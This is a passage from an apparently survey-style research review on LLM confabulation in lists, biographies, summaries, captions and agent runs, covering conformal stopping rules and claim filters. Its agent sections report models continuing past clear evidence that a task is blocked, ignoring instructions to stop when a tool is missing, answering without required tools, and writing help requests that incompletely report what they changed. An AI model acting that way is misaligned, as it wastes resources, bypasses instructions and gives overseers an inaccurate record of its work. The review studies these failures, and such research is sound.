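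A more suitable reward would give a point for each true item, subtract a penalty for each false one, and let the model end the list with a note that it may be incomplete. The diary experiment by Prato and colleagues is somewhat encouraging, because models trained on answers of the right length learned to end new answers correctly. But a model that often stops after four items rarely tries a fifth, so it has little chance to learn that the fifth would have been right. The collapse that Che and colleagues found could then appear in lists as stopping too early, which a test would detect only if it measured recall as well as precision.

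## Stopping rules added to a trained model

A developer can also add software that ends a model's list early or deletes items from it, without changing the model's weights. This works even for models whose weights the developer can't see. Most of these programs give each item a confidence score, using signals like those described earlier, and remove items that score below a threshold. Choosing the threshold is difficult because a score of 0.8 rarely means an item has an 80% chance of being true.

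### Choosing a threshold from checked examples

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing such a threshold. Suppose a developer asks a model 99 list questions, scores every item in its answers and checks which items are true. For each list, the developer finds the safe threshold, the lowest one that removes every false item. If the model wrongly added white to the five Olympic ring colours, and white scored 0.6, the safe threshold would be just above 0.6. For a list with no false items, it would be zero.

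The developer sorts the 99 safe thresholds from lowest to highest and uses the 90th for all new questions. If a new question comes from the same source, its safe threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions when added to the sorted list. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the chosen threshold removes every false item. In general, with n checked lists and an error limit of α, the developer uses the threshold in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

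The 90% guarantee comes from the calibration, so it would hold even if the scores were random. But some false items would then score very high, and the threshold would have to remove nearly everything, leaving too little to be useful.

*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) uses calibration to decide how many answers to draw from a model. The method samples answers one at a time, discards any that are improbable or too similar to earlier ones, and stops when the collection is likely enough to include at least one acceptable answer. If each answer had a known 30% chance of being acceptable, seven answers would satisfy an error limit of 10%, because 0.7⁷ is about 0.08. That chance is unknown in practice, so the researchers used checked examples to set the thresholds for discarding answers and stopping. In tests on trivia questions, news summaries and X-ray reports,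 the average failure rate never exceeded the limit.

This guarantee is too weak for a list, since green and four wrong colours would satisfy it. Quach and colleagues also calibrated a rule that selects individual sentences and limits the chance that any of them is wrong, which is closer to the guarantee required for a list.

### Deleting doubtful claims

In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) applied the threshold method to GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets. They had GPT-4 split its answers into separate claims and checked the claims by hand. In the main version, a claim scored higher the more often it appeared in five further answers to the same prompt.

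Only about a quarter of the original biographies were free of false or unverifiable claims. Filtering raised this share to about 80% and removed around half of the claims. For questions from Google searches, it raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points and removed a quarter of the claims. For mathematics problems, it produced a similar improvement and removed only about a tenth of the claims.

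Asked for a biography of John Estes, GPT-4 listed four people, including a politician and a screenwriter. After filtering, only the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes remained.

Filtering has the same effect as stopping sooner when the doubtful items all come at the end, as they did there. When a doubtful item comes early, as in the list of halogens, a filter can delete it and keep the true items after it, which stopping sooner would lose.

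### Multiplying the chances

The method of Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, scores a whole answer. A second language model estimates the chance that each claim is right, assuming that all the claims before it are right. Multiplying these estimates gives the chance that everything so far is right. For a list of four items, the calculation might look like this:

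| Item | Score | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.980 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.951 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.903 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.813 |

If the scores were perfectly calibrated, an error limit of 10% would mean a threshold of 0.90. The full list scores 0.813, so the software rejects all four items, even though the first three would have passed on their own. It then uses another answer to the same question or abstains.

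The same arithmetic could end a list partway. A rule that checked the product after each item would keep three items here, with a 90.3% chance that all three are true. This assumes that the fourth score is not evidence about the first three items. In real lists it might be, because an obviously invented fourth item is a reason to doubt the third.

Real scores are not calibrated this well, so Emmenegger and colleagues chose the threshold from checked examples. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 20 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o scored the claims. Abstention was an extra option that always passed and had a fixed weight of 10%. The method abstained 10% of the time when all 20 answers to a prompt passed, and 69% of the time when only one did.

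The researchers compared their method with the filter from Mohri and Hashimoto, and both stayed within their error limits. When the new method produced a biography, a judging model rated it more complete and helpful than the filtered ones. When the comparison included abstentions, the model rated the filtered biographies higher. In mathematics, strict filtering usually left a solution incomplete, while the new method's solutions were much more complete. Deleting claims probably harms a list less than a mathematical solution, because "blue, yellow, black" still makes sense without "white".

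Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, developed a calibrated rule, CROP, that does cut an output partway. It gives each step of a finished chain of reasoning a risk score, then keeps the longest opening stretch in which no score exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the highest one that satisfies:

(1 + number of checked examples with an error in the part kept) / (n + 1) ≤ α

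With 99 checked examples and a 10% limit, at most nine may contain an error. In one problem about trading cards, the model forgot to subtract eight lost cards from the total. That step had a risk score of 0.473, above the threshold of 0.156, so CROP cut the solution there. The last four steps scored below 0.05, but they relied on the wrong total.

With a 5% limit, CROP kept 81.6% of the steps in a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 77.9% for a rule that accepted or rejected whole solutions. The difference is within the margin of error. Scores that separated right steps from wrong ones better, as measured by AUROC, sometimes led to shorter stretches. One likely reason is that one false alarm near the start discards everything after it.

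Cheung and colleagues tested CROP only on reasoning, but their proof holds for any score the developer fixes in advance, including one minus the running product. Using that score would turn the calculation in the table into a stopping rule for lists that is calibrated even if the individual scores are inaccurate.

### The whole list or most of it

Most of these rules limit the chance that the output contains any false item at all. That becomes very demanding as a list grows. The table assumes that the items are independent and equally likely to be true:

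| Chance that each item is true | Longest list with at least a 90% chance of no false items |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 95% | 2 |
| 98% | 5 |
| 99% | 10 |
| 99.9% | 105 |

Each item in a list of 25 would need about a 99.6% chance of being true. A rule with this guarantee therefore shortens long lists even when nearly every item is true.

A limit on the average share of false items is much looser. A 10% limit would allow a list of any length in every row of the table. It would also keep all four items in the earlier example, where the expected share is 5%. One false item in ten is probably acceptable in a list of films to watch, but not in a list of drugs that are safe to combine.

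Mohri and Hashimoto tried a version that requires only a chosen share of the claims to be true, such as 70% for biographies. It removed fewer claims, though they describe the gains as small. *IntroConformal* (2026) limits the average share of false claims in answers about images and counts an answer with no claims left as having no errors.

The share of false items is harder to calibrate because a stricter threshold can make it worse. Suppose three items score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and only the middle one is false. Keeping all three makes a third of the list false. Raising the threshold to remove the last item makes half of it false. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), which uses this measure for medical answers, describes it as non-monotonic. CROP's guarantee depends on the error never falling as the threshold loosens, so its proof doesn't carry over directly to this measure.

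### Checking items one at a time

Before most of this work, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues tested a simpler method on lists, without a statistical guarantee, in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023). The model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers those questions and then writes a corrected version. In one example, a draft list of politicians born in New York included Hillary Clinton. The model answered "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" with Chicago and left her out of the final list.

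The main test used 56 questions of this kind, with answers from Wikidata, and the model Llama 65B:

| Method | Precision | True items per list | False items per list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.17 | 0.59 | 2.95 |
| Checks answered with the draft in the prompt | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| Checks answered together, without the draft | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Checks answered in separate prompts | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.79 |

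The best version removed 77% of the false items but also 36% of the true ones. On a harder set, with requests such as naming Mexican animated horror films, separate checks raised precision from 0.12 to 0.22 and removed almost no true items. These lists were short and mostly wrong before checking, so a current model would gain less.

About 17% of the items in the draft lists were correct, but the model answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly. The two figures measure different tasks, but they suggest that the model had information it did not use when writing the lists.

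One reason is that the check starts from a person and asks for a birthplace, which is the easier direction in the tests by Calderon and colleagues. The check also doesn't imply that the answer is New York, whereas a half-written list of New York politicians prompts the model to add another.

Dhuliawala and colleagues argue that a model tends to repeat false claims already in its context, and precision was lowest when the draft stayed in the prompt. On the harder set, checking with open-ended questions gave a precision of 0.22, compared with 0.19 for yes/no questions. In some examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever claim a yes/no question contained.

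A separate check can still repeat an error. If a model firmly associates Barack Obama's birth with Chicago, asking the model about his birthplace probably won't lead it to remove him from a list of people born there.

### When the guarantee fails to help

A conformal guarantee applies to the average error rate across questions. If half of the questions concern famous people and have a 1% error rate, and half concern obscure people and have a 19% error rate, the overall rate is 10%. This meets a 10% limit, but someone who asks only about obscure people gets errors at nearly twice that rate.

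The guarantee may also average over possible sets of checked examples, while a developer usually has just one set. Mohri and Hashimoto split their 50 prompts in half 1,000 times, chose a threshold on one half and tested it on the other. The share of fully correct answers had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the splits, though chance differences between test halves of 25 prompts would explain much of that. Learn-then-Test, the method Quach and colleagues used, addresses this problem. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) explains that it keeps the error below the target with a stated level of confidence, whereas conformal risk control, which CROP uses, limits only the expected error.

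New questions also have to resemble the checked ones used for calibration. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on models that could consult reference documents. The guarantee broke down when the questions differed from the calibration data or the material contained distractors. A threshold chosen on lists of well-known films may therefore fail on a list of an obscure artist's manga, where the risk of confabulation is greatest.

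With strict limits, the filters often returned empty answers. The usual measure counts an empty answer as correct because it contains no false claims, so a filter can reach its target by deleting everything. Chen and colleagues recommend also reporting how many answers still contain at least one claim, and how many of those are fully correct.

A filter can only remove claims. GPT-5.4's lists in BeQu covered about a quarter of the reference facts, and no filtering threshold could have raised that share. Chain-of-Verification is a partial exception because the model rewrites its answer at the end. On questions that each had several short answers, the version with separate checks raised recall from 0.38 to 0.46 and precision from 0.40 to 0.50.

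A developer who wants fuller lists could ask for more items than needed and then filter them. The longer requests in BeQu produced additional supported facts mixed with many unsupported ones, so the result would depend on how well the scores separated the two. The developer would also have to calibrate the threshold on lists produced by the same long request. A threshold chosen on short lists would offer no guarantee for longer ones, because they contain more items that could be false.

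## Whether long-form answers fail in the same way

Like a list, a biography is a series of claims, and after each one the model either adds another or stops. Biographies fail in the same way as lists only if their claims become less likely to be true as the answer goes on, and only if this happens because the model runs out of facts it can reliably recall before the answer reaches its expected length.

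A decline in accuracy over a long answer is fairly easy to measure, but the measurement doesn't show what caused it. Writers tend to begin with broad facts and move on to details, which are easier to get wrong. An early error could also lead to later ones if the model tries to keep its story consistent. And a model that works from a document or an image could rely less on that source as its own text grows. To distinguish these explanations from the model running out of true things to say, an experimenter has to change how much it has left to say and keep everything else the same.

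### Biographies

Ivgi and colleagues found that when models wrote lists, they went from true items to false ones to repeats. The researchers also had Pythia models write biographies of 25 people at each of five levels of popularity, without specifying how many facts to include. Software split each biography into single claims, and ChatGPT 3.5 checked them against Wikipedia. For the least-known people, larger models made more claims and more false ones, much as they did in lists. These totals don't show where in a biography the false claims fell.

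Another measure did follow the text from start to finish. It divides the number of distinct tokens by the total, so it falls as a text repeats itself. Wikipedia passages of up to 512 tokens typically scored 0.7 to 0.8. Scores for weaker models dropped below 0.5 after about 150 tokens, and Llama 3 8B's score also fell faster than that of the human text. The biographies therefore became more repetitive as they went on, but repetition doesn't show whether a text is true or false.

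*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of exhaustion. The researchers asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and varied the requested length from 100 to 500 words. Their software checked each claim against a Wikipedia page and then, if the page didn't support it, against Google results. Its verdicts matched those of human judges on 89% of a sample of 786 claims.

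Precision fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as Hendra virus, it fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%.

These averages don't show how accurate the added words were. If a longer biography is roughly a shorter one with more at the end, the second hundred words were about 89.9% accurate and the next three hundred about 89.4%. Accuracy by sentence follows a similar pattern, at 97.1% for the first sentence, 92.0% for the second, and 90.8% for everything after the first. Most of the drop therefore comes at the start. An opening sentence usually gives a profession and a date of birth, which are easy to get right. If GPT-4o were steadily running out of facts, its accuracy should keep falling, but it barely fell between 200 and 500 words.

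Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the length of the preceding text affects accuracy. GPT-4o wrote about a person's early life or personal life, then wrote 200 words about their career. The career section was about 92.5% accurate whether the first part had about 100 words or more than 400.

To test whether running out of facts lowers precision, the researchers compared 400 words on one topic with 200 words on each of two. Over each set of prompts, both conditions covered the same topics in equal amounts. Splitting the words between two topics raised precision by 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points. For early life and personal life, for example, precision rose from 82.5% to 85.4%.

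Exhaustion predicts this result, since 400 words about a minor actor's childhood will use up more of what a model knows than 200 will. But the longer section also needs finer detail, so the test can't separate running out of facts from moving on to harder ones. In a biography these may be much the same process, because once a model has given the broad facts, only details remain. GPT-4o also had to fill the requested 400 words, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would otherwise have stopped sooner.

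Zhao and colleagues conclude that exhaustion is the main cause of the decline. They acknowledge that they tested mostly one model and couldn't examine what it still knew. Asking the model single questions about facts missing from the biographies would have given some indication of this.

### Five questions in one prompt

When a model writes a biography, it chooses the facts and can put the surest ones first. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) removed that choice by asking 16 open models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, five questions about each of 600 Wikipedia topics. Each model answered the questions both separately and in one combined response. In the combined responses, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first requested fact to 30.1% for the fifth.

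The researchers suggest that handling several requests at once puts a growing load on the model, but the later questions may have been harder. Another model wrote the questions from full Wikipedia articles and could easily have started with the basics. Most of the tested models got only 30–50% of the questions right when they answered them separately. Accuracy on the questions placed first was higher, at 51.3%, even though combining questions generally made models less accurate. This suggests that the first questions were easier than the rest.

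Asking about each fact separately still shows whether a model can supply it at all. For nearly every model, the separate and combined answers were either both right or both wrong on 73–78% of the facts. Most of the remaining facts were ones the model got right when asked separately but wrong in the combined response, which means it could supply them but failed to retrieve them there.

### Early errors that lead to later ones

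Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) showed in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* that a model can make false claims that it can recognise as false. They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions, which asked whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a series of flights connects two cities. GPT-4 began with yes or no about 96% of the time, before working on the problem. When that first word was wrong, it made up a justification. For instance, it answered that 9677 is not prime and gave its factors as 13 and 745, which multiply to 9685.

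In a new session, GPT-4 identified 87% of its own false claims as false, and ChatGPT identified 67%. The models made these errors because they stayed consistent with an early mistake, not because they lacked the knowledge. Both made far fewer mistakes when prompted to think step by step before answering.

Zhang and colleagues tested models that are now obsolete, using questions that pushed them to commit to an answer immediately, which a biography doesn't require. They only hypothesised that snowballing also occurs in open-ended text.

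Zhao and colleagues tested that hypothesis by putting errors into the first sentence of GPT-4o's biographies and then having the model write the rest. In one biography, they changed Harrison Ford's birth date from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943.

| Part of the biography | Precision, original opening | Precision, altered opening |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.1% | 83.0% |
| Second sentence | 92.0% | 91.5% |
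| Everything after the first sentence | 90.8% | 91.2% |

The errors hardly spread. In the ordinary biographies, a claim that followed a false one was slightly more likely to be false (a correlation of about 0.1), with no clear effect on later claims. However, a wrong birth date is a mild test because very little else in a biography depends on it. A wrong occupation, such as calling Ford a surgeon, would have been a harder test.

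*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) reports a much stronger effect. It compares how often an unsupported claim follows another unsupported claim with how often one follows a supported claim:

relative risk = P(next unsupported, given this one unsupported) / P(next unsupported, given this one supported)

The ratio rose with model size, from 1.28 to 2.85. Some of that must come from topics the model knew nothing about, where every claim is unsupported. Among answers with both supported and unsupported claims, the ratio still rose, from 1.08 to 1.71.

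That restriction removes only part of the problem. Suppose that 20% of the claims are unsupported in half of these mixed answers and 60% in the other half, and that the unsupported claims are scattered at random within each answer. An unsupported claim then follows another one 50% of the time and follows a supported one 33% of the time. The relative risk is 1.5, even though no error caused another. Exhaustion would also raise the ratio, because it would cluster the unsupported claims at the end.

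The same objection applies to the runs that ul Islam and colleagues found. Models got the next answer right 57% of the time after four right answers in a row, but only 24% after three wrong ones. Half of the topics were among Wikipedia's most viewed pages and half among its least viewed, so a run of right answers may just mean the topic is famous. The altered biographies are better evidence about causes because the experimenters introduced the error themselves. They suggest that small errors, at least, don't explain why later claims are worse.

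### Summaries of a document

Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* that the end of a long summary was often its least faithful part, even though the model had the source document in front of it. They tested four models with prompts that asked for up to 2,000 words on a source of 8,000 tokens. They divided each summary into five equal parts and scored each part from 0 to 1 on how well the document supported its claims.

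With the longest sources, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 0.76 in the first part to 0.61 in the last. Mistral 7B usually showed no such decline. With sources of 3,000 tokens, its score rose from 0.73 to 0.83.

Llama hadn't run out of facts, because the source document supplied them and a summary about a third as long can't have included them all. This failure is therefore different from the one in lists, even though the curve looks similar.

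Yang and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' attention. By its final sentence, Llama was attending much more to its own summary than it had earlier, while Mistral's attention stayed about the same. That fits the idea that models draw less on the source as they write, but it's a correlation across very few models, which differ in many other ways. The researchers also tried summarising the source in chunks and merging the results, which cut the gap between the last part and the average of the other four from 10.3 points to 2.0. This method keeps the model close to its source, but it also has the model write several short texts before the long one.

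In a comparison on news articles, summaries written by people became less faithful around the middle but recovered by the end, so the decline in the models' summaries isn't simply a feature of summaries. The scoring could exaggerate that decline, because it compares each claim with one source sentence at a time and can give a low score to an accurate closing remark that draws on several sentences.

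Zhao and colleagues found that a longer preceding text did no harm. This doesn't conflict with the result for summaries, because their biographies were much shorter and the model wrote them without a source text that it could drift from.

### Image captions

Image captions also contain more errors toward the end. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) found that three older models, including LLaVA-1.5 from 2023, mentioned objects that weren't in the image markedly more often in the later parts of their captions.

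Detail and faulty scoring could both contribute to such an increase. Feng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?*, found that later parts of captions describe smaller objects, which are harder to identify. They also checked by hand the errors that CHAIR, a standard measure of false objects, had flagged in LLaVA-1.5's captions of 500 images. More than 55% weren't errors. CHAIR treated a mention of seats for passengers as a claim that there were passengers in the picture. It also counted real objects as false if the reference captions omitted them, as in the caption tests described earlier. Both problems were worst in detailed captions, so Feng and colleagues consider the usual evidence for late errors less credible.

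Zheng and colleagues argue that context, rather than length itself, causes the errors. They cropped images to about a third of their area. In a separate test, they put two sentences describing the image into the prompt and asked the model to describe other details. Both changes made false objects appear earlier in the caption, and adding more sentences to the prompt moved them earlier still.

Zheng and colleagues think the model has fewer objects left to describe, so it turns sooner to ones it isn't sure of. They present this as an alternative to the usual explanation based on length, but it is almost exactly what exhaustion means. Their results are also the best evidence for exhaustion in these long-form studies, because they changed the amount left to describe and the errors shifted. Cropping also removes surroundings that help a model recognise objects, and a fuller prompt also gives it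 more text to attend to. But these side effects are quite different, and the errors shifted the same way in both tests.

When Zheng and colleagues had models describe the same images with five different prompts, about 30% of the false objects appeared in only one caption, and the rest appeared in more than one. The models apparently had particular objects they were likely to add next, as a model might always choose white if it had to name a sixth ring colour.

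Han, Cho and Hong (2026), in *From Token Correction to Claim Admission*, use the image itself to decide where a caption should stop. For each sentence of a finished caption, their software calculates how much the image contributes:

support = average log-probability per token with the image − the same average with a blank image

The rule always keeps the first sentence, then cuts the caption at the first later sentence whose support is below a threshold. With LLaVA-1.5, the share of captions containing a false object fell from 21.9% to 10.9%. Nearly any rule that shortens captions would lower that figure, so the share of mentioned objects that are false is a better guide. It fell only from 7.1% to 5.8%. The rule also needs a source that can be blanked out, so it can't be used when a model writes a biography from its parametric knowledge.

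### Writing only from the reliable steps

A model that reasons before it answers could first sort its material and then write only from the reliable part. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this with a method called Calibration-Aware Generation.

To make the training examples, they had a model reason about a question and write a long answer. Software split each reasoning step into claims and checked them with a search engine. A step was labeled "reliable" if the share of its claims that the search supported reached a threshold, and "unreliable" otherwise. Steps with nothing to check got a separate label. GPT-5 then rewrote the answer so that its facts came only from the reliable steps. In a check of 1,000 examples, 96% of the rewritten answers added nothing to the original reasoning and answer.

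The model learned to produce the reasoning, a label after each step and the selective answer in one pass. In a second round of training, a smaller model wrote its own responses and learned from a larger model's predictions for each token. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over five sets of questions. The abstention baseline either answers a question or declines it entirely, like the models trained to say "I don't know" to single questions.

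| Version of Qwen3-8B | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.2 | 79.4 | 65.6 |
| Abstention baseline | 32.5 | 32.1 | 30.2 |
| Labelled reasoning, first round | 70.8 | 73.1 | 69.1 |
| Labelled reasoning, both rounds | 69.7 | 76.8 | 70.6 |

The baseline's fall to 30.2 says more about the score than about how truthful its answers were. The measure, called VeriScore, can't compute recall from a complete list of true facts, because a long answer has no such list. Instead, it sets an expected number of supported claims, K, which is the median number in models' answers to that set of questions. If an answer has n claims and S of them have support, then:

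precision = S / n

recall = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K

A refusal has no supported claims, so its recall and F1 are both zero. Suppose K is 20 and a model's typical answer has 30 claims, 18 of them supported. The answer's precision is 0.60, its recall 0.90 and its F1 0.72. If the model declines half of the questions and answers the others as before, its average F1 is 0.36. If it answers every question but leaves eight unsupported claims and two supported ones out of each answer, its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.80.

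The baseline's precision also fell by nearly half, but this doesn't necessarily mean it made more false claims, because refusals evidently score zero for precision even though they contain nothing false. The figures are therefore unsuitable for comparing abstention with the other methods for anyone who prefers no answer to a wrong one.

VeriScore also rewards stopping at a particular point. As with lists, while S is below K, an extra claim is worth adding if its chance of having support is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 66%, for example, a claim with a 35% chance is worth adding. Once S reaches K, recall can't rise any further, and a new claim helps only if it is more likely to have support than the average claim so far. A model can therefore guess a good deal without lowering its score until its answer reaches the usual length. Luo and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.2 to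 0.6 for calling a step reliable and got the best results at 0.4 to 0.5.

After training, Qwen3-8B's answers were 63% shorter, while its reasoning was only 12% shorter. To check that the labels were responsible, Luo and colleagues flipped some of them at random. Answers became longer when the researchers marked unreliable steps as reliable, and shorter when they did the reverse. Research on lists lacks this kind of test, in which changing a signal about reliability changes how much the model says. But the test concerns the length of the whole answer, and the model filters claims wherever they occur, so the results don't show whether accuracy still declines toward the end.

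Training the model to select its claims couldn't make up for missing knowledge. Qwen3-8B's precision on biographies rose from 30.7% to 44.0%, so more than half of its claims still lacked support. Letting the original model consult retrieved documents raised its F1 on biographies from 39.9 to 84.4, whereas the labelled reasoning alone raised it only to 49.6.

### Which explanations the designs support

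| Design | Best supported explanation | What it can't separate or rule out |
|---|---|---|
| One topic or two at the same length (Zhao and colleagues) | Exhaustion | More detailed claims |
| False opening sentence (Zhao and colleagues) | Something other than spreading errors | Errors with larger consequences |
| Five questions in a fixed order (ul Islam and colleagues) | Growing load | Harder questions later on |
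| Summaries of long documents (Yang and colleagues) | Losing touch with the source | Closing remarks that the scoring marks down |
| Positions of false objects in captions (Zheng and colleagues) | None in particular | Exhaustion, smaller objects and false alarms |
| Cropped images and fuller prompts (Zheng and colleagues) | Exhaustion | Changes in helpful context |

Captions fail most like lists do, followed by biographies, where the effect in GPT-4o was small. Summaries get worse for some other reason. None of these position studies covers the strongest models of late 2026. The biography and summary tests that found a decline also specified how much the model should write, so they can't show where it would have stopped on its own.

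The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that later claims are less accurate because they are more detailed. A test could compare equally specific claims about people the model has learned a lot about and people it has learned little about, with no length requested. If accuracy falls because the model runs out of facts, the decline should begin later for the people it has learned more about. If it falls because the claims become more detailed, equally specific claims should be about as accurate near the end of a biography as near the beginning.

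## Whether agents fail in the same way

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model writes an action, such as a web search or a computer command. The software carries it out and adds the result to the model's text, and the model then chooses another action. The loop ends when the model picks a finishing action or reaches a limit set by the developer. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a minimal search agent with three actions: search the web, open a page and stop. When no useful step remains, such an agent can stop or take one more step, which is much the same choice a model faces at the end of a list.

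One weakness of the comparison is that an agent gets a response to every step, whereas a model listing an artist's songs from memory gets no response to a false title. If an agent tries to edit a file and the computer rejects the edit, the rejection becomes part of the text from which the model predicts its next action. The agent can still continue despite this evidence that it should stop. Over-persistence means continuing after the agent's own observations show that it cannot finish alone.

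### Coding tasks that need outside help

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, built a benchmark called ImpasseBench to measure over-persistence in agents that write code. They took 102 solvable repair tasks from ten Python projects and added twelve kinds of obstacle. Six require outside help, such as a file system that the agent can't write to. Three let the agent make a repair but not test it. Two are temporary faults that clear after one or two failed attempts, and in the last, the reported bug is already gone. Eight models attempted the tasks in 19,371 runs, each with a budget of 80 steps. This budget was enough for 98.5% of the runs with no obstacle or a temporary one.

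For every fault except the temporary ones, a written rule defines when the agent has seen enough evidence. Suppose an administrator account owns the source code. One refused edit isn't enough, because it could have several causes. Under the rule, the evidence is sufficient once the agent has also checked who owns the folder, or has tried and failed to change the permissions. Software finds this point by matching the agent's commands and the computer's replies against the rule. When only outside help can remove the obstacle, the agent gains nothing by continuing past this point, just as a model listing the colours of the Olympic rings gains nothing by continuing after the fifth.

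Where outside help was needed, 98.6% of runs reached the evidence point, after 7.5 steps on average. Yet 33.5% of runs used up the whole budget. Runs made an average of 38.9 more tool calls after the evidence point, and only 20.3% ended within ten steps of it.

The models behind these averages differed sharply. The two GPT-5.6 models never used up the budget, and the two Qwen3-Coder models used it up in fewer than 1% of runs. Each model had about the same number of runs, so the other four (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.5) must have used it up about two thirds of the time. Over-persistence doesn't simply rise or fall with ability, since the GPT-5.6 models were the best at ordinary repairs and the Qwen models were the worst.

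### A way to ask for help

Chen and colleagues repeated every run with an added tool that handed the task to a human, and they instructed the agent to use it for persistent problems it couldn't fix.

| Runs that needed outside help | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average step at the evidence point | 7.51 | 7.52 |
| Average tool calls after it | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Ended within ten steps of it | 20.3% | 45.7% |
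| Used up the budget | 34.0% | 6.7% |

The first budget figure is 34.0% rather than 33.5% because the table covers only pairs of runs that both reached the evidence point. With the tool, the agents acted on the evidence much more often, though they found it no sooner. The tool also reduced the share of runs with requests that the researchers classed as unsafe from 3.89% to 0.68%. All of these requests came after the evidence point.

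In the list experiments, by contrast, most models confabulated more when told to give only facts they were sure of and then stop. That instruction required a model to judge its own certainty, whereas a coding agent could base its decision on error messages it could read. The agents also had a specific action to choose. Chen and colleagues added the tool and its instructions together, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

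Even without the new tool, an agent could end a run honestly by calling a tool named "task_complete" and marking the result as unverified. Chen and colleagues therefore say that the over-persistence did not come from the lack of a way to report failure. But an agent that hasn't managed to change a line of code has little reason to pick a tool with that name, much as a base model without a stop token could end a list only by changing the subject. At least some of the over-persistence probably came from how the researchers designed this way of ending a run.

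A better way out of a blocked task didn't help every model. Qwen3-Coder 30B asked for help in only 19.7% of the runs that needed it. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues added a monitor, a program that detected patterns such as a refused edit followed by a refused change of permissions. It then reminded the agent to review what work was still possible and offered a request form with the observed errors already filled in. On 102 new tasks, the share of runs in which Qwen asked for help rose from 16.3% to 42.5%. The software removed the obstacle whenever Qwen asked, and the share of tasks Qwen eventually repaired rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. Its success on tasks without obstacles barely changed. The reminder contained no new facts about the obstacle, so in many of the runs where Qwen failed to ask, it already had the information it needed.

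Making it easier to stop also led some agents to stop too early. In ten runs, the agent handed over the task without a repair, although the fault was temporary and would have cleared after two failed calls. Nine of those runs were by GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, though some of that drop could be chance.

An agent that stops at the right time still has to leave a usable account of its work, as a model should when its list may be incomplete. GPT-5.6 Terra rated 3,149 requests for help and found that 99.7% fully described the obstacle, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of what the agent had already changed or tested. It didn't see which model had written each request, but it rated its own requests highest, so its ranking of the models may be biased.

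### Tasks with a missing tool

The agents in ImpasseBench had to try something before they could tell they were stuck. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler case, in which an agent could see the problem before its first step. Their method, FeasiGen, starts with tasks that have a fixed set of tools. Three strong models solve each task, and any tool that all three use counts as essential. The researchers then remove the essential tools, so an agent might be asked to make a payment without a payment tool.

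This produced 1,036 tasks from four existing benchmarks. Two people checked a sample of 283 and concluded that 94.7% were impossible. In most of the exceptions, another tool could do the same job.

Every model had instructions to judge first whether the task was feasible, to reply "STOP" if it lacked a necessary tool, and not to substitute its own knowledge for the tool. Even so, GPT-5.5 wrongly continued in 23.5% of cases and Qwen3.5 9B in 73.9%. The highest rate for any one benchmark was 99.1%, for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on customer-service tasks with long conversations. Depending on the model, runs that continued used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as runs that stopped.

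Some of these failures have more to do with the model's wording than its judgement. The scoring counted a run as continuing unless the model wrote "STOP" or a close equivalent. A model that suggested outside services to the user had probably detected that the tool was missing, but its run still counted as a failure.

In other cases the model gave an answer. Cheng and colleagues report that models sometimes completed impossible tasks correctly. In 91 of the 100 such cases they read, the model had answered without using any of the required tools. They suspect that the models had memorised answers to public benchmarks. However, their count of correctly completed tasks for each model equals the number of tasks on which the model continued at all (223 for GPT-5.5, for example). The count therefore probably includes wrong answers, and some of the supposedly memorised answers may be confabulations.

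Neither thinking nor larger size reliably reduced wrongful continuing. Thinking lowered it by about 15 percentage points in two Qwen3.5 models but raised it from 40.0% to 44.7% in the largest. The largest Llama 3.1 model did worse than a smaller one. In Cheng and colleagues' figures, the Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters (48.9%) did better than the one with 122 billion (57.8%), although they write that Qwen3.5 improved steadily with size.

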